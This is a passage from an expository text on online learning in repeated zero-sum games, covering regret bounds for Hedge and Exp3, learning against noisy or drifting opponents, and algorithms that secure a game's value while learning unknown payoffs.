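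**How fast the player learns.** After each reply, the player adds 1 to a score if the reply would beat its last move under the usual rules, subtracts 1 if it would do so under the mirrored rules, and changes nothing if the opponent copied the last move. It believes in the usual rules while the score is positive and in the mirrored ones while it is negative. If the usual rules apply, the three changes have probabilities 1 − 2e/3, e/3 and e/3, and their mean is 1 − e. The mirrored case is the same with the signs reversed. By Hoeffding's inequality with w = 2, the chance that k replies leave the score at 0 or on the wrong side is at most

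exp(−k(1 − e)²/2).

**The total.** Adding this up from k = 0 gives at most 1 + 2/(1 − e)² wrong guesses on average. Each costs 1 − e, so the shortfall is at most

(1 − e) + 2/(1 − e).

At e = 0.2 the bound is 3.3. Over 1,000 rounds an informed player expects about 799, and the uninformed player expects at least 796. The actual shortfall is smaller, about 0.6 if the player tosses a coin whenever the score is 0.

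| e | Informed player's payoff per round | Most the learner can fall short in total | Rounds to earn it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 | about 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 201 |

The rule only counts replies, so the player can use it without knowing e. The player still has to know that the opponent is trying to win, because noise doesn't help distinguish a best responder from a worst responder in the mirrored game.

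With more than three actions, the player can play each action for k rounds in a row and note the most frequent reply. At e = 0.2 with ten actions, k = 36 is enough to identify all ten best replies with probability at least 99.9 percent, but this takes 360 rounds. Even then the player may not reach V, because several actions may beat the expected reply, and an informed player would choose the one that also does best against the random moves. The player may never learn which one that is from the opponent's replies, and would then fall short of V by an amount proportional to e in every round.

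### When mistakes carry information

Real opponents are unlikely to make mistakes completely at random. The standard alternative is quantal response, which *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) describes as a statistical version of the best response, where an action's probability rises with its payoff. In the common logit form, the probability is proportional to exp(λ × payoff), and a higher λ means fewer mistakes.

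Suppose such an opponent responds to the player's last move in rock-paper-scissors with λ = 2. It picks the winning reply with probability 0.867, the tying one with 0.117 and the losing one with 0.016. An informed player nets an average of 0.75 per round, and a player who guesses the wrong direction nets 0.10. By the same calculation as before, the total shortfall is at most about 2.4.

The opponent's mistakes help most in larger games. The player can recover the whole payoff matrix, including the cells that uniform noise would hide, by sorting the opponent's replies to each action by frequency into wins, ties and losses. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) reports a related effect in games where one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. The responder's suboptimal choices give the leader information about its preferences that perfect best responses would hide.

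An opponent can also be noisy because it is learning from imperfect data. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies opponents in zero-sum games that run a low-regret algorithm on noisy payoff scores. A player who knows the payoff matrix, the algorithm and the opponent's average long-run response to the noise can still earn more than the value of the game, by an amount of order √T under suitable conditions. The paper uses the value as its benchmark because the opponent's low regret rules out gains over it that grow linearly in T.

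### Odds that drift

If the odds change slowly, the benchmark becomes the best reply to the current odds in each round, and old observations can mislead. A player who knows the matrix and sees the moves can base its estimates on only the last w rounds. Chance causes an error of order 1/√w, and drift causes an error of up to about w times the change per round. If the expected payoffs shift by 0.0001 per round, the two errors are equal at w ≈ 460, at about 0.05 each. Together they can cancel the whole edge of 0.1 available against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent. If the payoffs drift by B in total over T rounds, the best window gives a regret of order B^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

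A player who sees only its own payoffs also has to keep checking buttons it has given up on. Xiaojin Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, works out what this costs for payoffs between 0 and 1. Let A be the number of buttons, B a cap on the total drift and Q a cap on the total variance, counting the noisiest button in each round. If the player knows both caps, the lowest worst-case regret is, within a logarithmic factor,

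A + √(AQ) + (AQBT)^(1/3) + √(AT) · min(B, √B),

or T if that is smaller. The four terms are the costs of trying each button once, estimating fixed means, following drift through noise, and watching for buttons that have improved. With three buttons, 10,000 rounds, B = 1 and the highest possible noise, they are 3, 87, 422 and 173. The last one remains even without noise. If there is neither noise nor drift, one look at each button is enough.

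Restarting UCB1 whenever a change is detected is not a reliable remedy. Regret of order ln T requires pressing the inferior buttons very rarely, and an improvement in a button can't be detected if the player hardly ever presses it. Zhang quantifies this conflict for a family of noiseless games in which one neglected button may suddenly become the best. If the player keeps its regret at r when nothing changes, its worst-case regret after one such change is of order T/r, for r up to about √T. A player with logarithmic regret against fixed odds can therefore lose nearly a constant amount per round after a single change. Protecting against that change requires accepting regret of order √T even when the odds never change.

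Banerjee and Peng (2005), in *Efficient No-regret Multiagent Learning*, add a constant share γ of random exploration to a low-regret algorithm that sees only its own payoffs. Against fixed odds, the algorithm's average payoff comes within ε of the best response's with high probability, after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε and the other parameters. They prove a similar result for opponents whose odds keep changing but converge. The exploration limits how small ε can be. With payoffs from −1 to 1 and γ = 1 percent, the theorem for fixed odds covers only ε above about 0.08, which is most of the 0.1 that the best response averages against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent.

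## Bounds that hold against any sequence of moves

Every method so far assumes that the opponent follows a rule or plays with odds that change slowly, if at all. Without such assumptions, a player can still keep its external regret, measured against the best single action in hindsight, to order √T. This bound holds whatever moves the opponent makes, even if the opponent knows exactly how the player learns.

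### Why the player has to randomise

Against fixed odds, it worked well to play the best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors knows that the player does this and breaks ties in favour of rock:

| Round | Opponent's earlier moves | Player's best reply to them | Opponent's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | rock (tie-break) | paper |
| 2 | paper | scissors | rock |
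| 3 | paper, rock | paper | scissors |
| 4 | one of each | rock (tie-break) | paper |

From round 4 the pattern repeats, and the player loses every round. After 999 rounds its net payoff is −999. The opponent has used each move 333 times, so playing any one action in every round would have scored 0, and the external regret is 999.

Any deterministic player has this weakness, since an opponent who knows the player's algorithm can predict every move.

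The simplest fix is to choose at random among the actions that have lost least so far. Blum and Mansour show that if the best single action loses L\* rounds, such a player expects to lose at most ln n + (1 + ln n)·L\*. With three actions and L\* = 300, the bound is about 631 expected losses. This guarantee is still poor because an action with just one more loss than the leaders gets no probability, so the player often puts all its probability on one or two actions, which the opponent can target.

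### The Hedge algorithm

Hedge lets an action's probability fall gradually as it drops behind. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduced it with the story of a gambler who splits his stake among his friends according to how well each has been betting. They adapted it from an earlier algorithm by Littlestone and Warmuth. For a player with full feedback, it works as follows:

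1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, choose each action with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.
3. After the opponent plays b, multiply the weight of every action a by exp(η·u(a,b)).

The weight of an action is exp(η × the total it would have earned so far), where η is the learning rate. For 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, a good rate is about 0.047, so an action's weight rises by about 5 percent in a round it would have won and falls by about 5 percent in a round it would have lost. An action 50 points behind the leader is about a tenth as likely to be played as the leader.

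### The proof

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, which can't grow much unless the player earns some payoff. Let Wₜ be this sum at the start of round t, so W₁ = n. Let pₜ(a) be the probability that the player chooses action a in round t, and let gₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a)·u(a,bₜ) be the player's expected payoff in that round. Let G be the sum of the gₜ, and let G\* be the total payoff of the best single action.

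**The final sum is large if some action did well.** The best action's own weight ends at exp(ηG\*), and the other weights are positive, so

W at the end ≥ exp(ηG\*).

**In each round the sum grows by a limited factor.** Each weight changes by its own factor, so the sum changes by the average factor:

Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ = Σₐ pₜ(a)·exp(η·u(a,bₜ)) ≤ exp(ηgₜ + η²/2).

The inequality follows from treating the logarithm of the middle expression as a function of η. At η = 0, this function is 0 and its slope is gₜ. Its second derivative is the variance of the payoffs u(a,bₜ) under a reweighted version of the player's probabilities. This variance is at most 1 because the payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The logarithm therefore can't exceed ηgₜ + η²/2.

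**Putting the two together.** Multiplying the growth factors over all rounds gives

exp(ηG\*) ≤ n·exp(ηG + η²T/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by η,

G\* − G ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/2.

The first term is the cost of starting without a preference among the actions, and it is large when the player learns slowly. The second is the cost of overreacting to recent rounds. They are equal at η = √(2 ln n / T), where the bound is

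G\* − G ≤ √(2T ln n).

For rock-paper-scissors the bound is 1.48√T, which is about 47 after 1,000 rounds and 148 after 10,000. The earlier figure of 4.2√T came from cruder inequalities. Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, the guaranteed total now exceeds that of blind mixing after about 220 rounds instead of 1,760.

The proof doesn't depend on how the opponent chooses its moves. The opponent may even see the player's probabilities before choosing, as long as it doesn't see the action the player then draws.

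G is an average over the player's own draws, so the total in a single match can be lower. By a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent rounds, the actual total is at most √(2T ln 20) below G with probability at least 95 percent. After 1,000 rounds that is 77, so with the same probability the player finishes at most 124 behind the best single action.

The learning rate also depends on T. A player who doesn't know how long the match will last can run Hedge in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, restarting in each block with the right learning rate for its length. This multiplies the bound by at most 3.4.

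### Plans in place of actions

Each of the n options can be a single move or a plan that specifies a move for every round, and the proof stays the same. The bound depends on n only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly as options are added. With a million plans, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 166.

This helps with the opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors, against whom every single action earns about 0. Suppose the player adds three plans that cycle through paper, scissors and rock, each starting at a different point. One of them beats this opponent every round. With six options, the three actions and the three plans, the bound is 60, so the player's expected total is at least 940 out of 1,000.

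The player can also list every plan that changes its move at most once. For three actions and 1,000 rounds there are 5,997 such plans, and the bound is 132. If the opponent plays rock for 500 rounds and then paper for 500, the best single action totals 500, but a player using this list has an expected total of at least 868.

The player can give more initial weight to plans that seem more promising. If the initial weights sum to 1 and plan a starts with weight w(a), the ln n term in the regret against a becomes ln(1/w(a)). One of the plans can be a safe mixture, which a later section uses to limit the risk of exploiting a weak opponent.

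As with single actions, these comparisons hold the opponent's moves as they were.

### No player can do much better

Suppose a coin toss decides, each round, which of two actions pays 1 and which pays −1. Every player's expected total is 0, however it learns. The better action's total after T rounds is the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which averages about 0.8√T, or 25 after 1,000 rounds. No player can therefore guarantee an expected regret below 25 over 1,000 rounds, and Hedge guarantees at most 37.

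In rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds, the best possible guarantee on regret is between about 27 and 47. The lower limit comes from a random opponent, against whom the best single action in hindsight earns an average total payoff of about 27.

The gap closes as the number of actions grows. If independent coin tosses decide the payoffs of n actions, the largest of the n totals is on average close to √(2T ln n) when n and T are large. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) uses such coin tosses to show that the constant in this bound can't be improved in the limit.

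Very short matches are worse still. Blum and Mansour describe a game with 1,024 actions. In each round, the losing actions are a random half of those that have never lost, plus all those that have lost before. After nine rounds two actions have never lost, but any player's expected number of losses is at least 4.5. With n actions, a player can't expect to find the good ones in fewer than about log₂ n rounds.

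### From regret to the value of the game

Nash regret never exceeds external regret, so in any zero-sum game Hedge gives an average payoff of at least

v − √(2 ln n / T).

In rock-paper-scissors the player's average payoff is at least −0.047 after 1,000 rounds and −0.015 after 10,000. The player doesn't have to work out the safe mixture.

Two such learners playing each other give a proof of von Neumann's minimax theorem. Let "low" be the most the first player can guarantee when it must announce its mixture first, and "high" the most it can guarantee when the opponent must. Clearly low ≤ high, and the theorem states that they are equal. Let both players run Hedge against each other's mixtures for T rounds, each with regret at most R. Let g be the first player's average payoff, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the two players' mixtures. Then

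g ≥ maxₐ u(a,q̄) − R/T ≥ high − R/T,

g ≤ min_b u(p̄,b) + R/T ≤ low + R/T.

So high exceeds low by at most 2R/T, which shrinks to 0 as T grows. The proof also gives a way to solve a game approximately, since p̄ guarantees the first player at least v − 2R/T. Freund and Schapire's later paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, presents their algorithm for both purposes.

### When the player sees only its own payoff

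With bandit feedback the player can't update the weights of actions it didn't choose. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, solve this with Exp3, which runs Hedge on estimated payoffs. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, so that a loss is 0, a tie ½ and a win 1. In each round the player does the following:

1. With a small probability γ, pick an action uniformly at random. Otherwise pick one with Hedge's probabilities.
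2. Divide the payoff received by the total probability of picking that action, and take the result as its estimated payoff. Take 0 as the estimate for every other action.
3. Update Hedge's weights with the estimates.

Suppose the player picks paper with probability 0.2, and paper would win, for a payoff of 1. The player records an estimate of 1/0.2 = 5 for paper when it picks paper and 0 when it picks something else. The estimate averages 0.2 × 5 = 1, the true payoff. In general, an action with payoff x and probability p gets an estimate of x/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages x.

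The drawback is that the estimates can vary widely. In the proof for Hedge, the term ηT/2 comes from the spread of the payoffs in each round, which is at most 1. For an action with payoff x and probability p, the square of the estimate averages x²/p. Weighting each action by its probability cancels the p, so the weighted sum is Σₐ x(a)², which can be as large as n. The term ηT/2 therefore becomes about n times as large. Dividing the learning rate η by √n balances the bound's two terms again and makes the whole bound about √n times as large.

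The random picks in step 1 keep p from falling too low, so the player still notices when a neglected action improves.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the proven bound on expected regret is 2.63√(nT ln n). The bound doubles for payoffs between −1 and 1, so for rock-paper-scissors it is about 300 after 1,000 rounds and 950 after 10,000. These are 6.4 times Hedge's bounds. The √3 contributes a factor of 1.7, and looser constants contribute the rest.

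Against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 opponent, Exp3's guarantee becomes better than blind mixing after about 9,100 rounds. The guarantee for UCB1, which assumes fixed odds, does so after 38,000. UCB1's logarithmic bound beats Exp3's only after a little over 200,000 rounds.

*Gambling in a rigged casino* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 1995), an earlier version of the work, gave a regret bound of only order T^(2/3). Its proof treated the estimates as arbitrary numbers in a wide range. The 2002 proof lowers the bound to order √T by using the fact that an estimate as large as 1/p occurs only with probability p.

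Regret must grow to some extent with n. The 2002 paper proves this with a game in which one randomly chosen action gives a reward of 1 slightly more than half the time and the others do so half the time. If the better action's advantage is of order √(n/T), no player can try every action often enough to identify it reliably, so every player's expected regret is at least √(nT)/20 when T ≥ n. Exp3 is therefore within a factor of order √(ln n) of the best possible.

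Exp3's estimates vary so much that its regret in a single match might reach order T^(3/4). A variant, Exp3.P, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate and reduces the regret to about √(nT), apart from logarithmic factors, with any probability the player chooses. The constants are large, so for 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and a probability of 95 percent, the bound is about 7,100.

### An unknown matrix game

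The same 2002 paper applies these results to a player in a zero-sum game who knows only how many actions it has and the range [lo, hi] of possible payoffs. The player sees its own payoff after each round and nothing else, not even the opponent's move. The opponent may know the matrix and the player's algorithm. The player runs a version of Exp3 that restarts with a new learning rate whenever the best action's estimated total outgrows the current guess, so it doesn't need to know T. Its expected payoff per round is then at least

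v − (hi − lo)·[10.5·√(n ln n / T) + (13.8n + 2n ln n)/T].

As with Hedge, the guarantee follows from the player's low external regret. The number of actions the opponent has doesn't appear in the bound.

For rock-paper-scissors with unmarked buttons, the guarantee is an average payoff of at least −0.39 after 10,000 rounds and −0.038 after a million. A player who knows the match will last 10,000 rounds can tune Exp3 beforehand to guarantee at least −0.095. Earlier methods by Baños and Megiddo also reached the game's value in the long run, but very slowly.

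### How the coding of outcomes changes the bound

The bound √(2T ln n) covers the worst case, where the best action is only slightly better than the others. When one action does very well, the player can do much better than this bound, but the guarantee depends on the scores assigned to wins, ties and losses.

Suppose each outcome has a cost of 0 or 1, and in every round the player multiplies the weight of each action that incurs a cost by β, a number below 1. This is Hedge with β = e^(−η). Let cₜ be the share of the weight on those actions, which is also the player's expected cost in that round. The sum of the weights falls by exactly the fraction (1 − β)cₜ. If C is the player's total expected cost and C\* that of the best action, then

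β^(C\*) ≤ W at the end ≤ n·exp(−(1 − β)C),

and therefore

C ≤ (C\*·ln(1/β) + ln n)/(1 − β).

The number of rounds has disappeared. Freund and Schapire show that if the player knows a cap m on C\*, a suitable β gives

C ≤ C\* + √(2m ln n) + ln n.

The regret grows with the square root of the best action's costs, so it is small if that action rarely incurs any. If the player knows that some action will never incur a cost, it can set β = 0, which means dropping an action as soon as it incurs a cost. Its total expected cost is then at most ln n, which is 1.1 in rock-paper-scissors, however long the match. If the player knows only that the best action will incur at most 10 costs, its expected cost in the same game is at most 5.8 higher than that action's.

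A similar bound holds for gains. If a win counts 1 and any other result 0, and the best of the n actions wins at most m rounds, the player's expected shortfall in wins is at most √(2m ln n). If the opponent plays rock in all 1,000 rounds, paper would win every one. The bound on the expected shortfall is then 47 wins when wins are counted as gains, but only 1.1 when rounds not won are counted as costs.

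For a given learning rate, the player's probabilities are the same under either coding, because adding 1 to every action's payoff in a round multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Only the learning rate differs. The rate that goes with the gains bound is about 0.047, and with it the player fails to win about 24 rounds while its weight slowly moves to paper.

The gains bound is the useful one when even the best action seldom wins. Suppose the best of ten actions wins 20 rounds out of 1,000. The gains bound allows a shortfall of 10 wins from that total, while the bound for costs allows 70, which is more than the best action won.

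A further choice is what a tie should cost:

| Cost of a win, a tie and a loss | When it helps | Guarantee with three actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | One action would win every round | At most 1.1 non-wins |
| 0, ½, 1 | One action would win every round | Losses plus half the ties at most 1.1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | One action would never lose | At most 1.1 losses, any number of ties |

Freund and Schapire use the middle coding for rock-paper-scissors, which agrees with net payoff. If one action would win every round, the player's expected net payoff is within 2.2 of T.

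The last coding limits only losses. In the earlier game of betting and passing, suppose the opponent plays right in the first round and left in the other 999. A player who counts only losses starts by betting or passing with equal probability. After the first round, the player sees that betting would have lost and passes from then on. The player's expected number of losses is 0.5, within the guarantee of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, but always betting would have won 999 rounds.

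### Payoffs of both signs

All of these sharper bounds need a good guess at how the best action will do. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, remove the guess by letting the learning rate depend on the results so far. For payoffs between 0 and 1, their bound on the regret is

4·√(G\*·(1 − G\*/T)·ln n) + 39·max(1, ln n),

which is small when the best action wins nearly always and also when it wins hardly ever. If one action would win every round, the first term is 0, and for three actions the bound is 43. Over 1,000 rounds that is scarcely better than Hedge's 47. But it doesn't grow, and after a million rounds Hedge's bound is 1,482.

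In signed games, payoffs may be positive or negative. One algorithm for these games multiplies each action's weight by 1 + η·u(a,b) instead of an exponential. A tie, which pays 0, leaves the weight unchanged. Let Q be a cap, known in advance, on the sum of the best action's squared payoffs. With payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret is at most the larger of 2√(Q ln n) and 4 ln n. If a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, Q caps the number of rounds in which that action would not have tied.

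Suppose the best of three actions would win 40 rounds and tie 960. The signed bound on the regret in net payoff is 13, compared with 47 for ordinary Hedge. Converting the payoffs to costs of 0, ½ and 1 raises the bound to 67, because the 960 ties add up to a cost of 480.

Another of their bounds depends on the variance of the payoffs under the player's own probabilities, which the proof for Hedge replaced by 1. Adding the same amount to every action's payoff in a round doesn't change this variance, so the player gets the same bound whether it scores a win as 1 and anything else as 0, or a win as 0 and anything else as −1. Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz argue that bounds of this kind are more fundamental, because the choice of units should not matter.

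Shifting or rescaling the payoffs cannot turn a coding that scores a tie as a win into one that scores it as a loss, so the player has to choose between the two codings before the match.

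## Securing the game's value while learning the payoffs

In an unknown zero-sum game with value v, Exp3 keeps the player's total over T rounds from falling more than order √T below T·v, whatever the opponent does. This shortfall is called Nash regret, and it becomes negative when the opponent plays badly. Exp3 does not use the fact that one fixed matrix produces all the payoffs. A player who uses that fact can have much smaller Nash regret, which in some games stays below a fixed bound however long the match lasts. This is possible even if the opponent knows the matrix and the player's method, and sees the player's probabilities before each round.

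### Counting losses, not rounds

Conitzer and Sandholm assume that the opponent knows which game is being played, while the player knows only the family of games it belongs to. The player's loss in a round is the value of the game minus the payoff received, and the aim is to cap the total loss the player incurs before learning enough to secure the value.

The number of rounds the player needs to learn the payoffs would be a poor measure, because the opponent controls it. The opponent may reveal the whole game in a few rounds if it can win heavily in them. It may also hide part of the matrix forever, but this doesn't hurt the player if the opponent has to play badly to do it.

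One of their games shows both cases. Each side names a number from 1 to n, and whoever is closer to a hidden target wins. If both name the same wrong number, the player wins when it is too low and the opponent wins when it is too high. Every other result is a tie. Neither side can lose by naming the target, so the game's value is 0.

The player always names the middle of the range where the target may still be, rounding down. If the player loses and the opponent named a higher number, the target must be above the player's number, since the opponent was closer. If the player loses and the opponent named a lower number or the same one, the target must be below the player's number. Each loss therefore leaves at most half of the candidates, so after log₂ n losses, rounded up, only the target remains. This gives 7 losses for n = 100, but 6 are enough because each loss also rules out the player's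 own number, leaving at most 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1 candidates.

A single tie reveals the target. The two numbers are then either equally far from it on opposite sides or both equal to it, so the target is their average.

Suppose the target is 100 and the opponent always names the number just above the player's. The player loses with 50, 75, 88, 94, 97 and 99, then names 100 from then on and can't lose. If the opponent instead always names 1, the player wins every round and learns only that the target is at least 35, but doesn't need to know more.

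### Useless actions

In the earlier game with a circle of m useful actions and some duds, the player copies each action that beats it, and m losses reveal the whole circle.

If m is even, m − 1 losses are enough. They leave one member unknown, and the player takes every second member of the circle, choosing the half that doesn't include the unknown one. Playing these m/2 actions equally often secures the value:

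- If the opponent plays one of the same actions, the round is a tie.
- If it plays a useful action from the other half, that action beats the member before it and loses to the member after it. The player uses both equally often, so the expected payoff is 0.
- If it plays a dud, it loses.

With an odd m, taking every second member leads round the whole circle, so the player needs all m.

With 8 useful actions and 992 duds, the player loses at most 7 rounds before it can secure the value, and the number of duds doesn't affect this limit. Exp3's bound for 1,000 actions allows a shortfall of about 437,000 over a million rounds. The first bound is much smaller because the player knows the family of games in advance. Without duds, the player has nothing to learn, since mixing all the actions equally secures the value from the first round.

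### When the opponent can be lucky

In some games, losses can be capped only on average. One example is a version of matching pennies with m useful actions and d duds. The opponent wins if both sides choose the same action and the player wins if they differ, except that a dud always loses to a useful action. A win pays 1 and a loss 0, so the value is 1 − 1/m. The player has to randomise, and a lucky opponent may match its choice every time without revealing any duds.

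Conitzer and Sandholm prove such caps by dividing the match into stages. The player keeps the same mixture throughout a stage, which ends when the player learns something. Suppose that, against the opponent's strategy, the player loses λ on average in each round and the stage ends with probability p. The stage lasts 1/p rounds on average, so the player's expected loss over the stage is λ/p. To limit this loss, the player needs a mixture under which the opponent can gain only by taking a proportionate risk of revealing something.

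In this game, the player mixes equally over the q actions it has not yet identified as duds. If the opponent plays a useful action, the opponent wins whenever the player picks one of the q − m unidentified duds, which also exposes that dud. The opponent also wins if the player picks the same action, which has probability 1/q. The opponent's chance of winning exceeds the 1/m that the value allows by less than (q − m)/q, the chance of exposing a dud, so λ/p is less than 1. If the opponent plays a dud, it wins with probability at most 1/q, which is below 1/m. The player's expected loss beyond the value is therefore at most 1 per dud and at most d in total.

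### Optimism about unseen payoffs

The same idea works when payoffs are random. Shimkin and Shwartz (1995), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Strategies in Repeated Games. Part I*, studied a player who has a finite list of possible games and sees all moves and payoffs. They found that playing safely for the game that best fits the record can lose an amount proportional to T, but that biasing the estimate towards games with a higher value limits the loss to at most order log T.

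A small game adapted from O'Donoghue and colleagues shows why the bias helps. The player doesn't know whether r is 1 or −1:

| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | r | 0 |
| **down** | 0 | −1 |

If r is 1, the value is 0 and the player should always play up. If r is −1, the value is −1/2 and the player should mix equally. Suppose r is 1, but the player believes it is −1 and mixes equally. If the opponent always plays right, the player earns −1/2 per round on average and never observes r, so it never corrects its belief. After 1,000 rounds, its expected total is 500 below the value.

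A player who assumes that r is 1 plays up. If the assumption is right, the payoff is never below 0. If it is wrong, the opponent can gain only by playing left, and the resulting payoff of −1 shows the player that r is not 1. The player therefore falls half a point short of the game's value only once.

Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, randomly draws a game consistent with its observations so far and plays a maximin strategy for that game. Here it mixes equally between its two actions in half of the rounds on average, so it plays down a quarter of the time and falls a total of T/4 below the game's value over T rounds.

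O'Donoghue and colleagues apply optimism to every matrix with n actions for the player and m for the opponent. Payoffs average between 0 and 1, with noise. For each cell of the matrix the player computes

score = average payoff so far + √(2L/N), where L = ln(2nmT²)

and N is the number of visits to the cell. An unseen cell gets an average of 0 and N = 1, so its score is above the highest possible payoff. The player treats the scores as the real matrix and plays the mixture that secures its value.

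The regret bound takes three steps:

1. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, every score stays at or above the true payoff and exceeds it by at most twice the bonus √(2L/N). The exceptions add at most 1 to the expected regret.
2. Since no score is too low, the value of the optimistic matrix is at least v. The player's mixture secures that value under the scores, so its true expected payoff is below v by at most twice the average bonus of the cell it visits.
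3. The bonuses over N visits to one cell add up to order √(LN). Over nm cells and T rounds the sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, which gives order √(nmTL).

This worst-case bound is no better than Exp3's. But in simulated matches of rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs, the optimistic algorithm beat Exp3 on average over 1,000 rounds.

### A slightly wrong mixture

The real game may be much easier than the worst case, and one would hope for a much smaller regret there. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization*, show that the optimistic algorithm doesn't deliver it even in this game without noise:

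| | left | right |
|---|---|---|
| **up** | 2/3 | 0 |
| **down** | 0 | 1/3 |

The game's value is 2/9, and the player secures it by playing up a third of the time. For the first half of the match, the opponent plays left a third of the time, which holds the player to 2/9. The player sees down-right about twice as often as down-left, so down-left gets a larger bonus. Because of the bonuses in the optimistic game, the player's probability of playing up ends slightly below 1/3.

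For a match of a million rounds, the probability after the first half is about 0.326. The opponent then switches to left, against which the player earns about 0.005 less per round than the game's value. The bonuses shrink so slowly that the mixture takes about 167,000 rounds to recover, and by then the player has lost about 350. Quadrupling the match length T roughly doubles this loss.

Dropping the bonuses and playing the safe mixture for the average matrix observed so far doesn't help. Maiti and colleagues construct pairs of 2×2 games whose payoffs differ by about 1/√T from one game to the other. A player can't reliably tell the two games apart from T rounds of noisy payoffs, but their safe mixtures lie on opposite sides of some point. Whichever side the player chooses, an opponent who always plays the best reply gains about 1/√T per round in one of the two games. The total loss is therefore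 of order √T, even though both games are easy in the sense that neighbouring payoffs within each game differ by a constant.

### Letting the opponent's moves correct the mixture

After T noisy observations, an error of 1/√T in the player's mixture is unavoidable, but the player can control how long the opponent exploits it. Under the optimistic algorithm, the mixture moves by about T^(−3/2) per round, so correcting an error of 1/√T takes on the order of T rounds, and the player loses order √T in total.

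The opponent can exploit an error only by playing one column too often, which the player can see. Maiti and colleagues' algorithm starts near the estimated safe mixture. After each round it moves about 1/T towards the actions that do well against the column the opponent just played, staying within about 1/√T of its starting point. An error of 1/√T then lasts about √T rounds, and the player loses a constant amount in total. With a million rounds, an error of 0.001 in the game above disappears after about 1,000 rounds, and the player loses less than 1 point.

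If the opponent keeps playing left, the player's mixture drifts past the correct point, and the player earns more than the game's value. The opponent can then switch to right and profit while the mixture drifts back, but the player's earlier gain offsets this loss.

The player repeats the procedure with better estimates each time the number of rounds doubles. Each repetition adds a shortfall of order log T, so the total is of order (log T)². Maiti and colleagues proved this for every finite game if the player sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix after each round. When the player sees only the payoff of the cell played, they proved it for 2×2 games. In larger games the opponent can play some columns often and others rarely, so the player estimates some cells well and others badly.

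### Zhang's algorithm for every finite game

O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured that no bound of order log T, with a constant depending on the game, could hold against all opponents. In September 2026 Zhang came within one factor of log T of such a bound, with the guarantee mentioned earlier for players who also see the opponent's moves. It caps Nash regret at C(A)·(log T)², where C(A) depends only on the matrix A. The algorithm has four parts:

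1. **Fill the gaps.** Until the player has seen a cell h times, where h is of order (log T)², it treats the cell as a certain win, with payoff 1. For the other cells it uses plain averages.
2. **Choose a reference mixture.** From the mixtures that are nearly safe in the filled-in game, take one near the middle.
3. **Adjust.** After each round, shift the mixture slightly towards the actions that do better against the column just played. The less certain the payoffs involved, the wider the range of shifts allowed.
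4. **Rebuild.** When the number of visits to a cell reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on, start again from the current averages.

The first part adds a loss of at most 2nmh, because counting a cell as a win overstates its payoff by at most 2, on at most h visits to each of the nm cells. If the opponent never plays a column, its cells are counted as wins forever, but this causes no loss. As with r in the small game above, the opponent can benefit from the player's optimism only by playing the column and revealing its payoffs.

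The second part deals with games that have many safe mixtures. Some of these mixtures leave no room for adjustment, for example because they omit an action that other safe mixtures use. Zhang's reference uses every action that some safe mixture uses, and earns more than the value against every column where a safe mixture can. The player drops all other actions, because the losses from playing a bad action with even a small probability add up over a long match.

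The third part punishes an opponent who hides columns by rarely playing them. The opponent has to keep its columns in balance to hold the player to the value. If it often plays the columns the player knows least about, the visit counts soon reach the next threshold, and the player rebuilds with better estimates. If it avoids them, it plays other columns too often, and the player's shifts earn more than the value against those columns.

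The proof turns this into two inequalities for each period between rebuilds. Let V measure the accumulated cost of estimation errors and U the player's gain from lopsided play. Let ℓ be a quantity of order log T, and K a constant that depends on the game. Then

regret in the period ≤ Kℓ + KV − U,

V ≤ Kℓ + KεU,

where ε = 1/√ℓ. Substituting the second into the first gives (K + K²)ℓ + (K²ε − 1)U. Once ε is below 1/K², the last term is negative or zero, and the regret in the period is of order log T. Each cell triggers at most about log₂ T rebuilds, so the total is of order (log T)².

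The player doesn't need to know T. It runs the algorithm for 2 rounds, then 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, restarting each time. The logarithm of the length doubles with each run, so the last runs account for most of the bound.

C(A) can be so large because the proof works only once log T exceeds a power of K, and C(A) has to cover everything before that. The first part is also large in matches of ordinary length. With three actions on each side, in the run of 65,536 rounds, the player needs 5,145 visits before it relies on a cell's average. The bound 2nmh is then about 93,000, more than the number of rounds. In the next run, of about 4.3 billion rounds, the bound is about 325,000, which is negligible per round.

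### Without the opponent's moves

In 2026 Ito and colleagues showed why a player who sees only its own payoffs can't avoid regret of order √T. In an example game, one row gives 0 against both columns, while the other gives 0 against left and −1 against right, so the game's value is 0. The player doesn't know which row is safe, and noise turns each payoff into a random win or loss with that payoff as its average.

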